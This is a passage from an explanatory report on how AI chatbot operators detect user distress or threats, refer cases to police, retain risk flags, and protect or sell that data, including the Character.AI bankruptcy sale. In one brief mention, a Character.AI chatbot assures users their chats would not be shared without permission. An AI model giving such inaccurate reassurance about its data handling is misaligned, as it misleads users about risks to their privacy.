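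Imminence works better as a guide to how quickly an operator should act than to whether it should act. At Florida State, the accused man asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun about three minutes before he opened fire, according to logs that Mother Jones cites. That was too late for a human reviewer to stop him. At Tumbler Ridge, the warning came eight months before the attack. A rule that requires imminence can fail in both cases. An operator could instead call the police at once when an attack seems hours away, and send serious but less urgent cases to a threat assessment team of specialists in mental health and policing, who gather more information before anyone visits the user. This takes time and staff, and Pulitzer Center has described OpenAI's reviewers as already unable to keep up.

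Requiring specific details before telling the police protects novelists and angry teenagers, but it misses attackers who mention the place in one conversation and the weapon in another. Reviewers can catch more of these attackers by reading more of the user's history, but that reduces the privacy of everyone they clear. It would be reasonable to let them read it only after one conversation has raised a serious concern by itself.

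The people who decide should not be responsible for the company's reputation. Even by Kwon's account, OpenAI's investigators and legal department both report to him, the chief strategy officer. Outside experts would be more independent, but consulting them takes time and lets more people read the conversation. At a minimum, the operator should record what its investigators recommended, who overruled them and why. Such a record would have settled much of the dispute over June 2025.

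Appeals are harder to arrange for referrals than for bans. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban and can restore the account, but it can't undo a police visit. An appeal can still correct the record. If the operator concludes that it misread a short story, it should tell every agency that received the referral and ask them to delete the referral. The police may refuse, which is another reason to include the full exchange, with the assistant's replies, in the original referral.

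Users can appeal a referral only if they know about it. Telling them immediately could warn an attacker or put a potential victim in danger. Telling them after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, would avoid most of that risk, provided the police could ask for an extension while they were still investigating. Some people would be frightened to learn they had been reported, and some might stop using the assistant. But without notice, someone whose referral came to nothing may never find out why the police know their name.

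Employers and universities may be relying on threat checks that nobody carries out. The contracts for ChatGPT's business plans, which cover more than 9 million users, largely keep OpenAI from accessing those users' conversations, and an industry source told Mother Jones that threats made there probably go unseen. One threat assessment specialist had recently seen half a dozen cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at corporate workplaces. An institution that buys such a plan should ask whether anyone reviews threats on it. If nobody does, the institution needs its own threat assessment team and should tell staff how to report a colleague who frightens them.

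## Deciding what to keep, and who could later obtain it

An operator decides whether to refer a user to the police, but it has much less control over who obtains its records later. Once it has stored a flag or a transcript, an investigator can demand it, the other side in a lawsuit can ask a judge for it, a business partner can find a new use for it, and the operator can sell it in bankruptcy. The people who obtain it may have had no part in the feature's original purpose.

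Most of the known cases concern ordinary conversations, not flags. But stored flags make conversations easier to misuse, because a list of them works as an index. Anyone with the list can find suicidal users without having to read the chats of hundreds of millions of people, which would be impossible.

### Government demands

OpenAI publishes the number of government requests for user data it receives. Non-content requests cover details such as a user's name, email address and payment information. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT replied. In an emergency request, the police ask for data without a court order because they believe someone could die or be seriously hurt.

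The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its report for late 2025 and its transparency page, which gives the 2026 counts.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Content requests rose elevenfold in a year and a half, partly because ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to about 900 million in 2026. Requests per user still nearly quadrupled. Investigators may have learned that chat logs are useful, or people may be telling ChatGPT more.

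The counts don't show whether anyone asked for welfare flags, because OpenAI doesn't break them down by offence or kind of record. They also leave out referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative. OpenAI reports American national security requests separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for late 2025.

In late 2025, OpenAI handed over data for 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests, but for only one of ten emergency requests. So police don't automatically get the chats by calling a request an emergency.

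The legal protection depends on the type of record. In its *Government User Data Request Policy*, OpenAI promises American users that it will disclose content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, but it accepts a subpoena for non-content data. A judge has to approve a warrant, while a prosecutor can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. OpenAI's definitions don't make clear which rule would apply to a risk score, since it is neither something the user typed or ChatGPT replied nor much like a payment record, so a buyer should ask.

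Deleting records on schedule protects users only if nobody asks for the records before they are deleted. American authorities can ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain a warrant or subpoena. OpenAI tells users about a demand for their data before it discloses any, unless the law forbids telling them or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

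A school or employer that receives alerts has its own copies, so the police can ask it for them instead. Journalists can also request them from a public school. The Vancouver district accidentally released the student documents when it responded to a public records request.

### Lawsuits

People can also lose control of their chats through a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and worried that people who had used it to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted.

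OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Now it had to keep them until the court decided otherwise, except for customers of a few products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. If someone told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt that June and deleted the chat the next morning, OpenAI still kept it. One user asked to join the case so that he could object, and Wang refused.

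OpenAI challenged the order without success, then reached an agreement with the publishers, which Wang approved on 9 October 2025. Under the agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep chats that users deleted after 26 September. It still had to hold what it had already saved and keep saving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers also won access to a sample of 20 million older chats, after OpenAI removed identifying details. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names helps, but users may still be identifiable. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) that people often don't realise how easily several months of detailed chats can identify them.

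The preservation order couldn't apply to data OpenAI had already erased. An operator can't promise that a court will never order it to keep records, but it can control how much it holds when an order arrives.

Flags could also be used in more personal disputes. A father seeking custody might ask a court for the safety notices his former wife received, to argue that their daughter is unhappy living with her. This is only a possible reuse, but it would require no help from the operator, since the notices are already on the mother's phone.

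### Commercial reuse

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, lets people in crisis text with trained volunteers. In January 2022 Politico reported that the nonprofit had been sharing data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a company that its former chief executive had founded and in which it held a stake. Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer service staff handle difficult conversations.

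Crisis Text Line argued that it had removed identifying details and disclosed the practice in its terms of service. But someone texting about suicide is unlikely to read the terms first. Three days after the article, the organisation announced that it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete the data it had.

This case meets the standard for documented reuse. By Nissenbaum's test, the main problem was the change of setting. People had written for help in a crisis, and a company used their words to improve customer service. Crisis Text Line could reply that the income would help pay for more crisis counselling, which is a real benefit. But it could have asked people for permission once they were safe.

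In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, alleged that the online therapy company BetterHelp had promised to keep customers' health information private and then shared some of it with Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo. For instance, BetterHelp uploaded customers' email addresses to Facebook to advertise to similar people. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It didn't admit wrongdoing, and said it had never shared what customers told their therapists.

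That defence ignores the fact that being on a therapy company's list made the email address sensitive. A distress flag is sensitive in the same way, because an advertiser or insurer that learned an account had three flags could infer distress without seeing any messages. BetterHelp disclosed who its users were without sharing their conversations, unlike Crisis Text Line, which shared conversations with the names removed. An operator's promise should therefore cover flags and scores as well as conversations.

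The most common commercial reuse of chats is probably to train models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and most, but not all, let users opt out. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. Some companies kept chats indefinitely.

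King and colleagues found it hard to work out what the companies do. OpenAI alone relied on at least six policies. The study covers what companies disclosed, not what they did, and their policies may have changed since. It still gives a buyer reason to ask whether the operator trains on flagged conversations, and whether the contract overrides the default.

Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily remove it from a model already trained on it. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that models may retain personal information and that people can sometimes recover it. Regulators have occasionally gone further than requiring deletion of the data, though only after the harm had occurred. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children, to destroy any models they had built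 from the personal information of children under 13.

### The sale of Character.AI

In the invented example of Dana's university, the residence office's flags passed to a company that sells screening services. Something similar is now happening in an American court.

Character.AI runs a platform where people talk to fictional characters, including some that pose as therapists and doctors. At least seven families have sued it over suicides or mental health harms. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and set out to sell its assets, including the chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Registered minors held 2.1 million of those accounts. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in some of these chats.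 The chats came with users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged.

#### What the company had promised

American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data, but less than most people would expect. anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the restriction applies if the company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, prohibits giving personal information to unaffiliated parties. In that case, the company can sell the data if the sale is consistent with the policy. If it isn't, the court must hold a hearing, and a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert, must first advise the court on what customers would lose and how to reduce the loss.

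Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer, so it didn't need an ombudsman. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while looking for a buyer, and asked to see the earlier versions. The update may not have mattered, though. anoni.net found an archived version from August 2025 in which the company already said that it "may disclose certain information" in a sale of its assets.

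The attorneys general pointed to another line in the policy, which says "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A lawyer can reconcile the two statements by distinguishing the sale of a whole business from the sale of data, but a teenager would probably read only the second statement or ask the chatbot. Smalley reports that when users asked a Character.AI chatbot whether their conversations were private, it said it would share nothing "without your explicit permission".

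The rule gives companies a bad incentive to reserve the right to transfer all their data. If they go bankrupt, they can then argue that they don't need the ombudsman and hearing required of a company that promised never to transfer data.

The legal definition of personally identifiable information also leaves a gap that matters to employers. It covers details that people provide to obtain something mainly for personal, family or household use, so an employee who uses an assistant at work may fall outside it. Workers' data has commercial value. Smalley reports that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models.

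#### The first bid and the objections

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up the day before, as the opening bidder for its app and user data. The company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal the name, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

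Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the signed contract. In it, Character.AI made several statements about user consent, age checks and minors that would expire when the sale closed. The sale also depended on a court order that let the chats move without further consent and imposed no obligations that the buyer hadn't accepted.

Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the bid. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their concerns. The deal did not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or to delete a user's data on request. The buyer could also transfer all the data to an affiliate or a later owner without anyone having to tell the users, the states or the judge. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the bid, or at least to exclude children's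 chats and other sensitive data. According to Jones, they also wanted models trained on such data excluded.

Saubestre, a privacy analyst, was less pessimistic about the law. She told Smalley that the earlier privacy policy would bind a buyer until customers agreed to a change, though the buyer could offer them incentives to agree. Users can't be expected to know whether a privacy promise still applies after a sale when she and 42 attorneys general disagree about it.

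The states did win an independent review. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. On 18 November, the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role. She must report to the court before any sale, according to the North Carolina attorney general's statement in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

#### The auction

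Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December, but had to raise its bid to more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. That is about $1.18 per American account, though it also pays for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the technology, but not to users' chats.

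In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to "a data buyer". It said the new owner would keep the platform running, and that the data would move so that people could keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. The judge still has to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

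The company is right that continuity matters. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and a new owner that wants to protect someone at risk may need to know that the previous one had flagged her. But these reasons only justify using the data for the same purpose as before, not letting a buyer sell the flags again.

Excluding minors is a major concession, but it has at least two gaps. A 13-year-old who registered as an adult will presumably be treated as one. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 may now be 19, with an adult's account that still contains those chats. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors, including those of users who are now adults. Character.AI also didn't mention the risk scores or say what it will do with the minors' data it keeps.

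If the judge approves the sale, this will be a documented case of the flags passing to a new holder, but it won't yet be evidence that anyone has used them against the people they describe.

### What to keep, and for how long

The people observed are sometimes the ones who most need the records, so it would be a mistake for an operator to respond to these cases by deleting everything at once.

Someone who appeals a ban or a police referral needs the full exchange. If OpenAI had deleted ChatGPT's replies to the Brazilian farmer, nobody could check whether his lawyer is right to want them. A counsellor who sees Dana for the second time needs to know what they agreed the first time. An auditor can't measure false alarms without looking at some of the flags. Bereaved families who sue an operator rely on chat records to show what its chatbot told their children, so deleting those records quickly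 may protect the operator as much as its users.

These reasons support keeping particular records for particular people, but not keeping everything in one store for as long as anyone might need it. The limits below are suggested starting points, and local law may require different ones.

| Record | Who needs it | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| A flag that reviewers dismissed | An auditor checking their decisions | 30 days, then only a count |
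| The conversation behind an alert or a ban | The user, for an appeal | Six months after the user learns of it, or until the appeal ends |
| A note of the help someone received | The counsellor or nurse | The usual period for care records |
| A police referral, with the assistant's replies | The user and their lawyer | Until the case and any appeal are over |
| A log of decisions and reasons, without users' names or messages | An auditor or regulator | Three years |

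The time limit on keeping dismissed flags does the most to reduce how much data someone could later obtain. The detector in the worked case flags 11,335 people a week, and 9,985 of them are not at risk. An operator that keeps every flag for a year holds about 589,000, about 519,000 of them wrong. If it keeps them for 30 days, it holds fewer than 49,000. The false flags do little harm while the reviewers who dismissed them are around to explain. A company that buys them three years later may see only a list of people with risk scores.

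A score should therefore not outlast the conversation that produced it. Anthropic stated in 2025 that if its software flagged a chat for breaking its rules, it could keep the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. There may be good reasons for this, such as recognising people who repeatedly try to misuse the product. But once the chat is deleted, a user who disputes a score could no longer show what she had written.

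The period for appeals should start when the user learns about the decision, not when the operator makes it. Otherwise, someone who learns about a referral after a long police investigation could find that the evidence is gone. Users should also be able to download the conversation, or ask the operator to keep it longer, before it is due to be deleted.

The counsellor's note belongs with the counselling service, which already has rules on confidentiality. The note should record that Dana was struggling before her exams and accepted an appointment, and it usually doesn't need the transcript attached. The operator doesn't need a copy, and without one it can't sell or disclose the note.

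The institution should set these limits before the first flag and follow them routinely. Once it expects a lawsuit, it usually has to stop deleting anything relevant, and suddenly deleting records can look like destroying evidence. It should then ask its lawyers to define this legal hold as narrowly as possible. In the New York Times case, the hold first covered nearly everyone's deleted chats and was later narrowed to a list of accounts.

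Each retention limit has to cover every copy. If the operator deletes a flag after 30 days but the school received the alert by email, the flag may stay in several inboxes for years. The data path should show where each copy is kept, and someone at each place should be responsible for deleting it. Operators can also use technical methods to store less.

Finally, the contract should cover what happens to the flags if the operator is sold or goes bankrupt. The school or employer should ask the operator to promise not to transfer them to an unaffiliated company and to delete them if it closes. In the United States, the operator should also put this promise in its public privacy policy, because the bankruptcy rule depends on that policy. A lawyer should check how enforceable the clause would be in bankruptcy court, and the school or employer should keep a dated copy of the policy in case the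 operator rewrites it while looking for a buyer.

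## Designing the feature so that it is hard to reuse

Retention limits and contract clauses work only while people follow them. Design can sometimes hinder even someone determined to reuse the data, because what they need doesn't exist or is out of their reach. No single design choice blocks all five changes, and most design choices that help also make the feature protect fewer people.

### Responding inside the conversation

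The simplest choice is to send no alert. When Dana writes that she does not want to wake up tomorrow, the assistant asks whether she is safe, suggests people she could call and offers a helpline, but it creates no flag. The residence office then has no alerts to copy, nobody can count flags against her, and a company that buys the operator gets no list of distressed students.

The operator may still store the conversation and could search it later. It could also extend the feature to detect drug use or turn it on for staff. A new consequence can also appear within the chat, as when ChatGPT answers more cautiously after signs of violence.

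Chatbots are fairly good at offering help when the user states the danger plainly. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), researchers opened each test conversation with one of 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. If the chatbot didn't refer the user to help, they sent another statement of the same severity, up to five in all. Every conversation produced a referral, but a chatbot could miss four statements and still pass. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which scored each prompt separately, found a referral rate of 88% for suicide and self-harm.

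The weakness of this design is that the user has to accept the help. If Dana closes her laptop, nobody phones her.

Some people may prefer that. *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think …* reports a survey of 43 young people and 22 professionals about social media. Nearly three quarters of each group agreed that companies should use AI to send helpful information to users at risk. But 16 of the young people agreed that using AI to detect risk and intervene in any way is unethical. At least five young people must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they didn't think of a helpline link as an intervention.

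### Detection on the user's own device

A detector can run on the user's device, so that the result never reaches the operator. This makes it hard for a new recipient or holder to get the result. The operator can still change what the detector targets by sending out a new model, and anyone who controls the device, such as a school that manages a student's laptop, may be able to see the result.

Running the detector on the user's device also achieves little if the assistant runs on the operator's servers, because the operator has the conversation anyway and could run a second detector on it. On-device detection makes most sense when the assistant runs on the device too, or when the detector checks private messages that the operator can't read.

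Small models are still poor at recognising suicide risk. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to classify Reddit posts, and ran it on an iPhone with about 3 GB of memory. The table compares its accuracy with that of two larger models. The last column, calculated from the mix of posts in the data, gives the score a program would get by always choosing the most common answer.

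| Task | Menta | Larger models | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in a post | 82% | 80% and 82% | about 52% |
| Depression in a post | 80% | 76% and 78% | about 73% |
| Suicidal thoughts in a post | 60% | 68% and 72% | about 51% |
| Any sign of suicide risk in a user's posts | 51% | 73% and 87% | about 78% |

On the last task, a program that marked everyone as at risk would have scored higher than Menta and one of the larger models. Zhang and colleagues trained Menta to do well on both rare and common answers, which can lower this kind of score, but 51% is far too low to rely on.

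*On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on Apple phones and tablets. The models estimated stress on a five-point scale from 16 people's fitness-tracker data and self-reports. The two more accurate models were off by about half a point on average, close to the best programs trained on the same data, and the smallest model produced an estimate in under half a second. However, a score of 3 meant normal, so a program that predicted 3 every day could also have a small average error if most days were normal.

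A much larger local model did better at recognising a crisis. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, trained it to grade how chatbots treat vulnerable users. In scripted conversations with 3,000 chatbot replies, it caught 92% of the crises and flagged 14% of the turns, compared with 12% in the reference ratings. Keeman and Keeman produced those reference ratings by taking ratings from three commercial models and reweighting them using one psychologist's judgments. They also appear to have trained the model on most of the replies they tested it on, which would inflate the result.

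Even so, these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3.4% of the turns without a crisis. In the worked case of a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, the same rates would produce 1,380 correct flags and about 34,000 false ones, so only about 4% of flags would be right. This estimate is rough because the rates are for turns, not users, but it shows how much more accurate a detector's flags can look in a test with many crises than in use, where crises are rare.

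The model needs a Mac with 48 GB of memory or a PC with a good graphics card, so the "local" machine will often belong to an institution. If Dana's university ran it on a campus server, her messages would stay on the same campus as the residence office.

In *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) describe a psychiatric app they built that can run entirely on a phone. It is intended partly for soldiers, who may avoid treatment if they think their commanders could see the records. The app also has a cloud mode. A label under each answer shows which mode is in use, but a soldier who doesn't notice it could send information to the cloud that the private mode would have kept on the phone. The evaluation so far is preliminary.

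Bandara and colleagues also warn that federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data, protects people only during training. A vendor that advertises it may still process every conversation on a server.

Besides reducing accuracy, on-device detection means that no reviewer can dismiss a false alarm and the operator can't easily find out how many cases the detector missed.

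### Keeping no lasting risk score

Software can assess each conversation separately and discard the result once it has responded. Dana's university then couldn't count three flags in a term, and a new owner wouldn't inherit risk scores like the ones Character.AI kept. This prevents consequences that depend on a person's history, but not those that follow from a single flag. It also doesn't limit what the software can be set to detect or whom it monitors.

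Discarding the scores works only if the operator also deletes the conversations, because otherwise it can recalculate the scores from them. Anyone who receives alerts can also keep a private tally of them.

The software will miss someone who gets slightly worse every week without writing anything alarming on any one day. A score that expires after a week or two would catch some of these people without creating a year-long record. An operator that wants a longer record could let users decide whether to keep one and show them what it contains.

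### Letting the user choose the recipient

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free app called Samaritans Radar (Samaritans, 2014). Anyone on Twitter could sign up, and the app then searched the posts of everyone they followed for words and phrases that suggested distress. When it found some, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post and advice on offering support. The people whose posts it searched had not agreed to this, and nobody told them.

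Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it for good. Samaritans said critics had warned that bullies could use it, and that people who were struggling would censor themselves in a place where they found support. Because followers could sign themselves up for alerts, a bully could have used the app unchanged to get an email when someone they followed seemed most vulnerable.

The charity had argued that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, disagreed in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO: Samaritans Radar failed to comply with Data Protection Act* (2015). It pointed out that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet, especially if the writer wasn't in distress. Media reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. The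 app also kept a lasting count of flags against each person and set no limit on the number of recipients.

The regulator concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law. It knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage during those nine days, so the bullying is a possible misuse that remains undocumented.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact lets the person observed pick the recipient, which is the safer arrangement. No one can add another recipient without her agreement unless the operator changes the rules. But she can't control what the recipient does next, and she may not have chosen freely. A controlling partner could insist on being the contact, so she needs a way to remove him without the system notifying him immediately. The operator should also ask her every few months whether the choice still suits her, since friendships and marriages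 can end.

The main drawback is that the feature can send alerts only for users who have named a contact. If one user in a hundred had done so, only about 13 of the 1,350 people correctly flagged in the worked case would have a contact to be alerted.

### Notices without content

A notice can give a person's name and a reason to check on them without including what they wrote. This limits the harm a notice can cause. A school can't easily suspend a student over a sentence it has never seen, and an alert about self-harm doesn't also reveal that the student is gay. But a manager who learns only that an employee triggered a notice may still pass her over for promotion.

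The recipient also can't tell whether the child is facing an emergency or was writing a short story. Some parents will respond by searching their child's phone, which defeats the purpose. The notice could include the reviewers' assessment of urgency along with the time of the conversation.

### Warning the user first

MacRumors (2021) reported that Apple planned to warn children under 13 that their parents would be notified if they viewed a photo in which their phone had detected nudity. The warning would appear before the photo opened, so a child could avoid the notification by not viewing it.

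A warning like this makes it harder to add a recipient secretly, provided the operator keeps it accurate. If Dana's assistant had been required to name the residence office before every alert, students would have noticed the change that winter. The warning also lets a teenager with an abusive father explain why he shouldn't get the alert, if someone reads her reply before sending the alert. It doesn't stop a recipient from using the alert for something else.

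The warning prevents unnecessary reading only if the user gets it before a reviewer opens the conversation, not just before an alert goes out. Some people who see it will stop writing or move to another chatbot when they most need help. A warning is also a bad idea when the user seems to be planning an attack.

### Automatic deletion

Deletion works best when it is automatic. The software can encrypt each flag with its own key and set an expiry date when it creates the flag. On that date it destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. Neither a manager nor a later owner can then use the expired flags for a new purpose.

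Setting an expiry date on a flag doesn't stop the operator from misusing it before then, and it doesn't remove copies from a school's inboxes. The date should match the retention limit for that kind of record, so that nobody loses evidence needed for an appeal.

### Separate storage with logged access

The operator can store flags apart from grades, personnel files and advertising data, and give access only to the people who respond to them. The system records who opens each flag, when and why. A housing officer who wants to use the counselling service's flags then has to ask for access, and the system keeps a record of the request.

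The log can show that a flag went to someone new, but it won't stop an authorised person from using a flag for a new purpose. It is also useless if nobody reads it, or if its only reader reports to the manager who is misusing the flags. Access to the log needs limits too, because an entry showing that a nurse opened Dana's flag reveals that Dana had one.

Strict access rules can delay help at night. One solution is an emergency button that opens the flag immediately and requires a written explanation the next morning. Gaggle avoided the delay by using links that anyone who had them could open.

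### Publishing only group statistics

Group figures make it harder for an employer to impose a new consequence on one person, but nobody can use them to help a particular person in danger. They can also reveal more than they seem to.

Suppose a team of eight averages 4.0 on a ten-point stress scale. One person leaves, and the remaining seven average 3.5. If their own scores haven't changed, anyone who sees both averages can work out the leaver's score:

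(8 × 4.0) − (7 × 3.5) = 32 − 24.5 = 7.5

Her former manager now knows that she was under much more stress than her colleagues, and could mention it to her next employer.

#### Minimum group sizes

Survey companies usually hide results for very small groups. Microsoft's survey product, Viva Glint, by default requires at least five responses before showing a group's results (Microsoft, *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*). It may also hide a second group's results so that nobody can work out the first group's score by "simple math" (Microsoft, *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality*).

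Neither rule protects the person who left, because teams of eight and seven both have more than five members and neither survey contains a group too small to display. The leak comes from comparing the team's averages on two dates. An employer could prevent this by withholding a team's new average until several people have joined or left, or by rounding. If the averages in the example are rounded to whole numbers, both become 4 and the employer learns nothing useful about her.

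Employers can also weaken the minimum. Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds* includes an example with a threshold of three. Gallup's *Are there times when I won't receive a report* gives a default of four, which administrators can raise. Workday's *FAQ* says that employers can choose any number from three up, and that managers see comments exactly as employees wrote them. In a team of three, people will probably recognise each other's writing.

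#### Differential privacy

A stronger remedy is to add measured random noise to the published figures. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. It limits how far any one person's answer can change the probability of any published result:

probability with her answer ≤ e^ε × probability with a different answer in its place

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, one person's answer has no influence, which makes the statistics useless. At ε = 1, the answer can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

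On a scale from 1 to 10, one person can change the average of eight people by at most 9 ÷ 8, or about 1.1 points. A common method adds random noise whose typical size is this maximum divided by ε. With ε = 1, a true team average of 4.0 might appear as 2.9 or 5.1. Someone who repeated the subtraction would multiply the noise along with the averages, and their estimate of the score of the person who left would typically be off by more than 13 points, which exceeds the full range of the scale.

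The employee is well protected, but the team's average is now nearly useless. For 800 employees, the same protection adds only about 0.01 points of noise to the average. Differential privacy therefore suits a large company much better than a small team.

Repeated surveys weaken the protection. Twelve monthly surveys at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 12, which guarantees almost nothing, since e^12 is about 163,000. Keeping the yearly total at 1 with this method requires twelve times as much noise in each survey. A buyer should ask for the total ε over a year rather than the ε for each survey.

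In 2025 the American standards institute NIST finalised guidelines for judging vendors' claims about differential privacy. NIST warns in its slides that programming mistakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect the original data if someone hacks the server. It also doesn't hide facts about a group. If the night shift is miserable, the noisy figures will still show it, and a manager could respond by replacing the workers instead of changing the schedule.

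The same problems affect summaries of AI chats. Anthropic's Clio system removes identifying details, groups similar conversations and discards small groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that an attacker can still extract private information from the summaries. *Urania* (2025) instead proposes a way to summarise chatbot use with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

### What a software update can undo

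The operator can reverse most of these choices in a software update, and the user may not notice. The operator can start sending alerts, upload the results of on-device detection, keep scores, add recipients, quote messages in notices, remove warnings, delay deletion, widen access or publish figures for smaller groups.

Apple has changed much about its photo feature, Communication Safety, while keeping detection on the device. Apple's current description doesn't mention the automatic notification to parents planned in 2021. Since iOS 18, if the family has set a passcode, a parent has had to enter it before a child under 13 can view a sensitive photo. The feature originally targeted nudity, and with iOS 27 Apple also included gore and violence. Apple lists iOS 27 as a requirement for reporting content to the company. If a child reports a sender, Apple receives the content and may forward the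 report to the police.

Apple documents these changes and may have good reasons for them. Apple still doesn't learn what the phone detects unless the child reports it. But the feature has gained a new target and possible new recipients, so a parent's approval from 2021 doesn't cover the current version.

A few choices are harder to reverse.

- The operator can't recover data that it never collected, or that it deleted along with every copy. An update can only start a new collection.
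- A motion sensor without a camera can't start taking pictures. Someone would have to install new hardware, which Ruth might notice.
- If only the counselling service holds the key to stored flags, neither the operator nor a later owner can read them. An update could still copy new flags before encrypting them.
- If each employee's phone adds the noise before sending an answer, the employer never has the true answer. In a team of eight, this makes the average nearly three times as noisy as adding noise once at the end.
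- An institution that runs a fixed model on its own machine can refuse an update. It then has to find and fix security problems itself.

For everything else, the buyer needs a legal right to refuse changes and a way to notice them. Someone should repeat the original tests after every major update. For on-device detection, they can disconnect a test phone from the internet, type an alarming sentence and check that the feature still responds. Then they should reconnect the phone and look at what it sends.

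## Setting rules and auditing whether they are kept

An operator can undo most design choices with a software update, so the people being observed also depend on rules about what anyone may do with a flag. Some of these rules are law. European law mostly limits how organisations use the data, while the new American chatbot laws mostly require operators to detect distress, without specifying what happens next. The contract and the institution's own rules must cover the rest, and someone has to check that people follow them.

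### Purpose limitation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires an organisation to specify its purpose when it collects personal data. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, part of a set of data protection guidelines, explains that the organisation may use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one. "To support student success" would probably be too vague a purpose.

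Suppose Dana's university were in the EU and wanted to use counselling alerts when reviewing whether students are fit to continue. To decide whether this new purpose is compatible with the original one, it would have to consider at least five factors.

- The link between the purposes: offering a student help has little to do with deciding whether she may stay.
- The setting in which it collected the data: the university told students that alerts went to counsellors, and it has power over them.
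- The kind of data: an alert about self-harm concerns Dana's health.
- The consequences: she could lose her place.
- The safeguards: encryption keeps outsiders from reading the alerts but doesn't protect her from the review panel.

The university would very likely fail this test. It could still go ahead if Dana freely consented or a specific law allowed it, but free consent is hard to show if refusing could count against her.

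Health data has extra protection. An organisation may not use it, even for a compatible purpose, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or saving the life of someone who cannot consent. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the protected categories to include sensitive information that an organisation infers, whether or not the inference is correct. A distress flag would therefore probably count as health data even if it were a false alarm.

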